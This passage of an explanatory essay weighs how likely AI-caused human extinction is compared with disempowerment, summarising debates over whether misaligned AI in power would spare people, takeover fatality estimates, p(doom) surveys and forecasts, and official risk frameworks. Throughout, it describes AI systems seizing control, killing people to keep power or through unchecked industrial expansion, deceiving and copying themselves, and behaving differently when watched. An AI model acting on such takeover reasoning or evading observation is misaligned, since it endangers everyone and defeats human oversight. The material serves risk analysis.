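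Hiding protects people from a disease, but it works less well against an adversary that keeps searching and learns from its failures. If the adversary has a 10% chance each year of finding and destroying each remaining group, the chance that all 1,000 are gone after a century is about 97%.

However, such a hunt would require an unusual motive. An AI system that killed people only to protect its power would have less and less reason to continue as the survivors became fewer and weaker. A few hundred fishermen on a remote island, for example, would not build a rival superintelligence. To continue, the system would have to be extremely cautious, want humans gone for some other reason, or be able to kill the survivors with negligible effort. Extinction could also follow without a hunt because, as the RAND researchers point out, a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural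 catastrophe.

Distance does not protect people from slow environmental change, because it reaches everyone. If the whole planet became too hot or too dark to grow food, 1,000 groups would be hardly safer than one, since the same cause would kill them all. People would normally have years to adapt to the change or stop its cause, but after losing control of AI, they might understand exactly what was happening and still be unable to stop it.

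### Would AI systems in power keep people alive?

Once AI systems no longer need people, human survival depends largely on the systems' goals. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that a superintelligence completely indifferent to humans would kill everyone. It could do so without attacking anyone, for example by collecting most of the Sun's light, which would freeze the Earth. Horses survived the arrival of the car in smaller numbers because some people like having them around, but Soares thinks making an AI system care slightly about humans is almost as hard as aligning it fully.

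Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that the system would gain very little by killing humanity. He guesses that doing so would increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Sparing people would mainly cause delay, since keeping the Earth habitable might set back industrial growth by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more on preserving nature or avoiding the deaths of strangers. Even a very weak preference for human survival could therefore outweigh what an AI system would gain by killing everyone.

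In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not spare the Earth just because doing so would take very little of its resources. The Earth fills about 0.000000045% of the sky as seen from the Sun, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost no sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to the same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is $77. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. Nor could you sell him an Oreo for $77, even if he would get $77 worth of enjoyment from it, because he can buy one elsewhere for less.

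The example shows that a low cost is not enough to make someone help, but Christiano's argument also assumes that the AI cares slightly about humans. Arnault might ignore a stranger's letter asking for $77 but still pay $77 to avoid killing the stranger.

Slight concern might not be enough either. Suppose an AI system could eventually reach a hundred billion billion stars, and sparing humanity meant giving up a billionth of them, or a hundred billion stars. If the system valued every star equally, it would spare people only if it valued their survival more than those stars. Christiano's argument is stronger if AI systems have many different goals, or if they value each extra star less the more they have.

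Soares and Christiano also disagree about what would happen if an AI system cared slightly about humans. Soares thinks it moderately likely that a system would care a little about something resembling humans, but says it might then replace them with a version it preferred. In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he adds that fulfilling people's wishes can ruin those people, for example if teenagers could commit themselves for ever to a foolish philosophy. Christiano answers that people who want to help usually try something else when the recipients object, and that respecting people's preferences often means letting them run their own lives. He argues that an AI system could see that people did not want to die without working out humanity's ideal future.

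Christiano's reply is convincing for an AI system that really cares what people want. It is much harder to say whether training would produce that concern. Humans are the only example of a species with this much power over others, and they have protected some weaker species and driven others to extinction. Developers do at least train AI systems to be considerate towards people, whereas nobody trained humans to be considerate towards the animals they wiped out.

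Trade offers people some protection while they can still do useful work. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi proposes giving AI systems the right to earn wages, own property and make contracts. He contrasts this with a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who imagine AI systems that still want to employ people, for example to maintain data centres. Even a system indifferent to people would have a reason to keep such workers alive until robots could do the work more cheaply. Soares thinks a sufficiently capable system could also turn the atoms in people's bodies into better trading partners.

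Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion of Soares's essay, suggested that an AI system might spare people because they remained valuable for science, or because it could not know how other powerful beings would react if it killed its makers. These beings might be aliens it met later, or whoever was running a simulation to see how it behaved. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) is addressed to unfriendly AI systems and tries to persuade them that exterminating humanity is not in their interest. Such reasons could matter if sparing people required very few resources, but relying on them would be reckless because they depend on how a superintelligence reasons about beings nobody has observed.

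Shulman makes the stronger point that an AI system could stop people from building a rival superintelligence without killing anyone. He estimates that assigning several superintelligent police to every human would take little energy compared with keeping the humans alive. This would completely disempower humans without making them extinct.

Christiano still thinks there is about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. In his view, the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover is conflict between powerful AI systems. Pausing for a few days to protect people would hardly matter to a system with no rivals, but during a war the same delay could let a rival win. Relatively weak systems might also kill huge numbers of people because they had no gentler way to win.

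Soares concedes that he cannot confidently rule out a small future for humans, perhaps in something like a zoo. He has given the question little thought because losing the rest of the universe matters much more to him. Shulman objects that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so anyone who warns of certain death should have good evidence for it.

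### How much less likely is extinction than disempowerment?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of human extinction if misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power. He expects about half of all people to die in such a takeover, averaging over outcomes that range from few deaths to extinction.

| Cause | Chance of extinction, given a takeover |
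|---|---|
| Industrial expansion makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% |
| AI systems kill people to gain or keep power | 5% |
| AI systems actively want to kill or transform people | 4% |
| **Total** | **about 25%** |

The figure for industrial expansion depends mostly on whether AI systems would have enough reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight reason, and a 20% chance that a slight reason would not be enough. The chance that they have a reason and that it is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. A reader of his essay put the chance of even a slight reason at no more than 10–15%. Using 12% in the same calculation lowers the 68% to about 10%, and extinction becomes the most likely result of a takeover.

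Greenblatt's answer also depends on how he defines extinction. He counts only extinctions within 300 years of a takeover, and he does not count people as dead if they willingly upload their minds to computers.

His estimate concerns a takeover by misaligned AI, but people could also lose their influence gradually while keeping property, legal protection or the goodwill of the systems that replaced them. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a hostile takeover, with a 25% chance of extinction if it happens, and a 6% chance of permanent disempowerment by gradual means, with a 5% chance of extinction. The total chance of disempowerment is 10%, but the chance of extinction is only

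0.04 × 0.25 + 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.013

or 1.3%, about an eighth as much. Extinction that did not involve a takeover, such as a terrorist's use of AI to design a plague, would have to be added separately.

Extinction would be almost as likely as permanent disempowerment if AI systems could run industry alone, expanded as fast as possible and did not care about people at all. It would be far less likely than disempowerment while AI systems still needed human workers, or if they had a strong and lasting concern for human welfare. There is too little evidence about the motives of future AI systems to justify either extreme. If AI can eventually maintain itself, a reasonable estimate is that extinction is between a tenth and a half as likely as permanent disempowerment. The higher figure applies to a violent takeover and the lower one to a gradual loss of influence.

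## What probability estimates say and how far to trust them

If extinction is between a tenth and a half as likely as permanent disempowerment, its probability depends on how likely disempowerment is. Many people who work on AI have estimated the probability of disempowerment or something similar. They call this estimate p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people use "doom" to mean that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.

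Individual estimates vary widely. Axios lists 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a "catastrophic outcome". Yann LeCun gives no number but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

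### The main estimates

Surveys at least put the same question to many people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their answers are now three years old. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the results of a 2022 tournament for experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held the tournament. It also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel whose ninth round of questions is covered in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

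Two researchers published personal estimates in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his in a post reproduced in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). Christiano (2026) gave his in a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked AI systems instead of people.

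| Date | Who answered | Event | By when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (now mainly of historical interest) | Tournament experts and superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% (medians) |
| October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| October 2023 | 661 AI researchers | Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | No limit | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
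| October 2023 | 655 AI researchers | AI advances cause the same outcome | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| 2025 | MIRI's research leadership | Human extinction, if governments do not intervene aggressively | None given | Above 90% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP's AI experts | AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
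| September 2026 | Hubinger | AI kills all humans | "Within the next decade" | Above 10% |
| September 2026 | Christiano | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
| November 2026 | 241 language models | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 10% |

Only the estimates from the tournament, MIRI and Hubinger are for extinction alone, and they range from 0.38% to more than 90%. Part of this gap exists because MIRI's figure assumes that governments do not intervene successfully. Someone who accepted the 90% but thought governments had an 85% chance of intervening successfully would put the overall probability at 0.15 × 0.90, or 13.5%, which is close to Hubinger's estimate.

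### A catastrophe that most people survive

LEAP's figures are easy to misread as probabilities of extinction. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would mean about 800 million deaths and leave more than seven billion people alive. If one in ten such catastrophes went on to kill everyone, the panel's 10% estimate would correspond to a 1% chance of extinction.

The LEAP panel's definition of the event also differs from the one in the survey by Grace and colleagues. If a war between AI-run armies killed a billion people but the survivors recovered, it would fit only LEAP's definition. The survey's definition covers a peaceful and permanent loss of human influence, which LEAP's does not.

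Both of LEAP's figures depend on a scenario. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An overall forecast also requires the probability of each scenario. If these were the only two and the rapid one had a 40% chance, the risk by 2100 would be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2%, or about 5%. The survey closed on 10 June, before AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem or broke into AISI's hardest test network. Those results make the slow scenario harder to believe, though the rapid one also requires great progress in physical work.

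Forecasters on both sides wrote that faster progress would raise the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill as many as 10% of people, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Carlsmith and Soares had the same disagreement about warning shots.

The panel was far less divided about smaller disasters. Experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Members of the public gave 35%. The superforecasters therefore think AI is likely to cause serious harm.

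### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He had worked on pretraining, the first main stage of training a language model. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability, and "could" is compatible with a low one.

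Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but did not call it fake. Coxon said researchers carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. According to Maxwell, Hubinger considers the risk from present models low and worries about more capable models that could improve themselves.

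The claim changed as it spread. CBS News kept "more than" in its headline, but Maxwell's headline gave the figure as 10%, and the article's summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger's post does not contain. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, quotes Hubinger correctly but summarizes his figure as over 10% "this decade", which would shorten his ten years to about four.

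Other people backed Coxon's warning without giving a number. According to paddo, two more Anthropic researchers called his account "broadly accurate", OpenAI's chief scientist called for "extreme caution", and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Coxon had joined Anthropic only in July and did not work on alignment, so the support of colleagues who do is more useful evidence than his own warning. It shows that alarm at these companies goes well beyond one unhappy employee. But people who work together hear the same arguments and see the same incidents, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among the same number of people judging independently.

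Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI before he headed safety at a US government institute, published his statement on 9 September. His 4% and 15% estimates are for a rapid acceleration of AI that leads to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". They are "all-things-considered" figures, so they allow for the chance that companies or governments act in time. He said they convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that he had no model that yields precise or stable estimates.

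A 4% chance of losing control in the first year and a 15% chance over three years imply a risk averaging about 6% a year in the second and third years, so Christiano seems to expect the danger to grow.

Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presents Christiano's statement as support for a warning about extinction, but Christiano wrote only that most people could die after such a loss of control. Multiplying the 15% by Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover gives about 4%. Greenblatt's figure covers the following 300 years, so the 4% is not the probability that everyone will be dead in three years.

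Two months later, in an interview on 16 November that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano described the chance of an AI takeover in the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This does not necessarily mean he had become more worried, because his earlier estimate of 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1% when measured in multiples. 10% is 2.5 times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%.

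He added that the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed, in which case he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his figures imply that superintelligence built at that speed would have at least a 30% chance of taking over within the year.

### How the question changes the answer

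Grace and colleagues gave each researcher only one of the three extinction questions, chosen at random, so comparing the answers shows the effect of the wording. The median estimate was 5% for the question about AI advances in general and 10% for the question about human inability to control AI. These estimates can't both be right, because any catastrophe that results from a failure to control AI also results from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than the broader event.

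No researcher saw both versions, so none gave inconsistent answers. The two means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

A fourth question asked the researchers to divide 100% among several kinds of long-run outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* again reports a median of 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", but a mean of 9%, compared with 14–19% for the other three questions. Respondents may assign less probability to the worst outcome when they also have to consider good ones.

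The wording of the question also affected the dates researchers gave. Some estimated how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others estimated the probability for fixed dates, and their combined answers implied 34 years. Researchers also expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every job only by 2116, although jobs are made up of tasks.

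Seeing examples first can greatly change people's estimates. In a related study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of almost a million when they first saw the odds of some rare events. Grace and colleagues think their own participants' quantitative training may have reduced this effect but do not rule it out.

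Few people have practice telling a 1% risk of extinction from a 0.01% risk, which is a serious problem for every figure in the table. Someone who thinks in round percentages will rarely write down 0.01%, while someone who has just read about lightning strikes and asteroid impacts may find 1% absurdly high.

Even careful organizations can misreport a question. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its post *Introducing LEAP* and its report after readers found an error in how it had described one question's framing, according to a reader's comment under the post. Newspapers leave out more of the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites headlines from January 2024 reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was the median answer to a question that also covered disempowerment without extinction. In Kauk's analysis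 of the same data, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

When answers are this spread out, the choice between median and mean matters a great deal. The median was 5%, so a typical researcher was not very worried, but higher estimates from others raised the mean to 16.2%.

### Who answers

Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part in the survey. Most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates, but the survey could not measure what nonrespondents thought about extinction.

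Participants who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures. This may be because the arguments are good and convince people who study them, or because the people who study them are already worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, so their skill in machine learning does not settle the matter. A representative sample of researchers may therefore include many who are poorly informed about the danger, and restricting the sample to the best informed may make it unrepresentative.

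*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides an extreme example of selection. In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised objections. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

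People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title don't represent the general public, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. The researchers also changed the survey question by telling people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5%". The analysis counts every answer in that range as 2.5%, even if the respondent thinks the chance is one in a million.

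The event also shows how unstable such opinions can be. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered it and none raised it, but ten people are too few to support any conclusion. The survey cannot show whether listeners changed their minds because the arguments were good or because they had just heard a persuasive speaker.

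### Why 241 language models are not 241 witnesses

Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the researchers' survey, word for word. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. The models named loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers and competitive pressures in 10%.

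Adding these answers to the human ones as a new body of opinion would be a mistake, because language models learn from text that people have written, including published surveys on this question. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Developers also train their models to respond in certain ways on controversial subjects. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.

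A standard formula shows how much shared sources matter. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, they contain as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With *n* = 241 and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. Nobody knows the real correlation, but models trained on much the same text probably share many of their errors. Their close agreement is what one would expect if they were repeating a common source.

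Repetition does not as easily explain why more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models have some knowledge of their own abilities, but says the data do not show this. Expensive models might instead have learned more of what AI researchers write. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, which counts against the idea that the answers reflect what AI can do.

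### Testing the forecasters of 2022

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, but the 2022 tournament also included questions about the near future. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) made their last changes to their forecasts in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

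Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
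| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups overestimated progress in clean energy, so they were not simply too cautious about technology in general. For example, superforecasters had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts had expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

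The experts did better than the superforecasters on the four AI questions. This makes the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction somewhat less credible, because people who expected AI to develop slowly had less reason to fear it this century. If the four questions had been independent tests, the results would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on whether language models would improve quickly, so they are closer to one test than to four.

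However, forecasters who were wrong about the speed of AI were not necessarily wrong about its danger. A superforecaster might accept that AI has arrived early and still expect people to control it. The institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate. The check is therefore a reason to distrust the tournament's timetable for AI, but it does not show which group's estimate of extinction was closer to the truth.

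More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Tests of AI systems might help forecasters in the meantime, although an OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* argues that these tests will become less useful as models get better at recognising when people are watching them.

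### What the numbers can and cannot establish

Estimates of the chance that AI will replace humanity cannot be checked against past cases, because no species has lost its place to machines it built. An insurer who puts the chance of a house fire at 1 in 300, by contrast, can check that figure against thousands of houses. Waiting does not help much either. If you think Christiano's 15% over three years and a sceptic's 1% are equally likely to be right, and three years pass without a loss of control, your confidence in the sceptic's estimate should rise from 50% to only about 54%, because the sceptic gave that outcome a 99% chance and Christiano gave it 85%.

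The surveys show that more than a few AI researchers are concerned about extinction or disempowerment. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of those who answered an extinction question put the probability at 10% or more. Even if everyone who didn't respond to the survey would have answered zero, about 6% of those contacted would have given at least 10%. A high p(doom) is also compatible with expecting AI to turn out well, since a majority of participants thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, and many of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more.

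Repeating a question in the same words can show how opinion is changing. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' median stayed at 5% for the general question and 10% for the one about control, even though ChatGPT came out in between and they moved their estimated date for human-level AI 13 years earlier. No survey of comparable size and wording covers the events of 2026. The September warnings show that some well-informed people are very worried, but they don't show that opinion across the field has changed.

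Comparisons between estimates from the same forecasters are also more useful than the absolute figures. An expert on the LEAP panel who is too pessimistic about everything will give high figures for both slow and rapid progress, and some of the error will cancel when we divide one by the other. The panel's median risk by 2100 is 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. This fivefold difference is decent evidence that informed people expect speed to matter a lot, but weaker evidence that either figure is right.

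Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the estimates cover different outcomes. Carlsmith's estimate, like the AI researchers' 5%, includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed "catastrophic outcomes", which is another category. If extinction makes up a tenth to a half of the AI researchers' combined risk, their median of 5% implies a 0.5–2.5% chance of extinction, and their mean of 16.2% implies about 1.6–8%. The tournament's experts, at 3%, then no longer look more optimistic than the researchers, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is only slightly below the range based on the median.

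This conversion makes the figures easier to compare, but no more reliable. They could all be too high because people find it hard to write down very small probabilities, or too low because forecasters have kept underestimating AI. Choosing between 0.5% and 10% depends on the arguments about motives, control and survival, since the people who gave these numbers had little else to go on.

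## Where official and company risk assessments place extinction

Governments and companies have to choose which dangers to prepare for before anyone settles whether the chance of extinction is nearer 0.5% or 10%. Many of them use a risk profile, a structured summary of the risks of a system or technology, usually by likelihood and severity. Extinction is often described as a tail risk in these profiles, meaning that it is judged very unlikely but extremely severe. That is roughly accurate, although many profiles cover only much less severe harms and don't list extinction separately. The description no longer fits loss of control, which several of the main documents of 2025 and 2026 treat as a core category.

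The simplest risk profile is a matrix. An assessor scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity, and often multiplies the two scores. A flood that scores 4 for likelihood and 2 for severity gets 8 points, while a dam failure that scores 1 and 5 gets 5, so the flood ranks higher. The method works tolerably well if each step up the scale means a similar increase in harm, but badly if a severity of 5 can mean anything from a burst dam to human extinction.

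### What counts as one risk

The AI Risk Repository, a catalogue compiled by researchers at MIT, draws 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. It sorts most of them into 24 subdomains, none of which is extinction or existential risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions of the subdomains.

The repository's subdomains mostly describe how harm comes about, and people could die out in several ways. The main scenarios for extinction or replacement therefore fall under different headings:

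- A misaligned superintelligence belongs under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The definition mentions systems that deceive people, seek power and spread copies of themselves.
- A terrorist's AI-designed plague belongs under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.
- Gradual disempowerment fits best under loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers people who delegate key decisions to AI.
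- The race that might lead companies to release unsafe systems has its own heading, competitive dynamics.

Each heading also covers much milder harms. The weapons heading includes cheap malware as well as engineered diseases, and the human agency heading includes people feeling less able to shape their own lives. To work out how much of the catalogue concerns extinction, a reader would have to pick out the relevant part of each heading.

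*AI Risk Profiles*, a 2023 proposal by Eli Sherman and Ian Eisenberg of the company Credo AI, is a template for the information that AI developers should disclose about a product before customers start to use it. "Long-term and existential risk" is one of its nine categories, alongside others such as privacy, security, and fairness and bias. This risk is defined as speculative and tied to future advanced systems.

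Giving existential risk its own category makes it hard to overlook, but assessors can easily leave that category nearly blank. A bank choosing a chatbot, for example, can check how often it leaks customer data but can learn little about human extinction from the product. The repository has the opposite problem, with substantial entries on misalignment and weapons but none that gives the total risk to humanity's survival.

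### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues used the repository's 24 subdomains to ask which AI risks matter most. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, to show how much harm they expected over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy, privacy and the environment. The levels for physical harm and financial loss were:

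| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

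The top level therefore includes both extinction and a financial loss of $100 billion in which nobody dies. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some AI-related risks, such as cybercrime, already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

If organizations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

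| Risk | Average severity | Chance of a catastrophic outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

These percentages are much higher than most of the extinction estimates discussed above, but they also cover disasters far short of extinction. An expert who expected AI-assisted hackers to do $100 billion of damage could give weapons and cyberattacks a high figure without expecting any deaths. Saeri and colleagues also warn against adding the 24 figures together, since the same disaster could count under several headings.

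### How an average hides extinction

Suppose an assessor has to rank two dangers. Danger A has a 10% chance of killing just over 1 million people, and Danger B has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion.

| | Danger A | Danger B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 million | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths | 100,000 | 8 million |
| Severity level | 5 | 5 |

Danger B has 80 times as many expected deaths as danger A, but A ranks higher in any matrix that uses this scale because both get the same severity score and A is 100 times as likely.

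The same thing happens with average severity. If each danger would otherwise cause level 3 harm, the averages are

A: 0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 3 = 3.20

B: 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × 3 ≈ 3.00

Adding a sixth level for extinction would raise B's average only from 3.002 to 3.003, because the step from a million deaths to 8 billion would still count the same as the step from minor to substantial harm. To rank risks by expected deaths, an assessor has to use estimated numbers of deaths instead of levels.

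Experts in the study put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from misaligned AI at about 17%, compared with 12.8% for false information. Yet of the two, only false information ranked among the five most severe risks, probably because experts thought it was more likely to do moderate harm, which raised its average severity.

Saeri and colleagues were trying to compare harms as different as lost privacy and mass death, so it would be unfair to blame them for not measuring extinction. They published the full spread of answers as well as the averages, and they acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equally bad. They suggest, for instance, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The scale is also coarse at its fourth level, which runs from about a hundred deaths to a million, a proportionally wider range than from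 a million deaths to the death of everyone.

The experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Some thought misaligned AI was unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", according to a summary of their comments, while others found it implausible with current systems. The experts specialised in AI risk but were not trained forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

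### What a five-year horizon leaves out

The Delphi study's horizon ended in September 2030. Saeri and colleagues thought a three-year horizon would tie the experts too closely to AI's present abilities, while one of 10 to 15 years would add a lot of uncertainty without making the results much more useful. The 2030 horizon is sensible for a government planning its next budget, but it excludes most of the period in which many people expect the danger of extinction to arise.

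If a 10% chance of extinction over a century were spread evenly across the years, the chance over five years would be about 0.5%. If the danger depended on systems that nobody will build before 2035, the chance over the next five years would be zero, although the chance over the century would still be 10%. The experts on the LEAP panel likewise placed most of the risk of a global catastrophe after 2030.

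The study's five-year horizon matters less to people who expect the danger soon. Christiano's 15% chance of losing control within three years, for example, would fall inside it. The horizon puts extinction at the edge of what the study covers only for those who expect it to take longer, or who think people would survive for years after a loss of control.

### Two international reports

Official scientific reports do not need a scoring system, so they can describe an outcome without assigning it a number. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, mentions extinction but takes no position on whether it is plausible. It concludes that the likelihood of loss of control is uncertain but that the harm could be extreme. It gives no probability or date, and says it is difficult to decide how likely a model must be to undermine human control before governments should require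 safeguards.

Loss of control is one of the eight risks examined, and it takes up about eight of the 52 pages on risks. Extinction itself gets much less space. The executive summary describes loss of control but doesn't mention that everyone might die, which some experts fear.

The United Nations General Assembly set up a separate panel of 40 scientists and other experts in 2025. The panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) does not mention extinction. The worst outcome it names is "catastrophic" harm, for which it gives no death toll or date. It includes loss of control among the risks, and warns that this risk grows as people give AI systems more freedom to act and use them to build successor systems.

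Yoshua Bengio chaired the first of these reports and co-chaired the UN panel, so his own opinions do not explain the difference. The two groups had different tasks. Bengio and colleagues deliberately concentrated on risks at the frontier of AI's abilities, where scientific understanding is weakest, and they accept laboratory studies and theoretical arguments as evidence. The UN panel covered a much wider range of subjects, from crop forecasts to endangered languages, and emphasised empirical data. It could describe in detail a teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot, but there is no case of human extinction to document.

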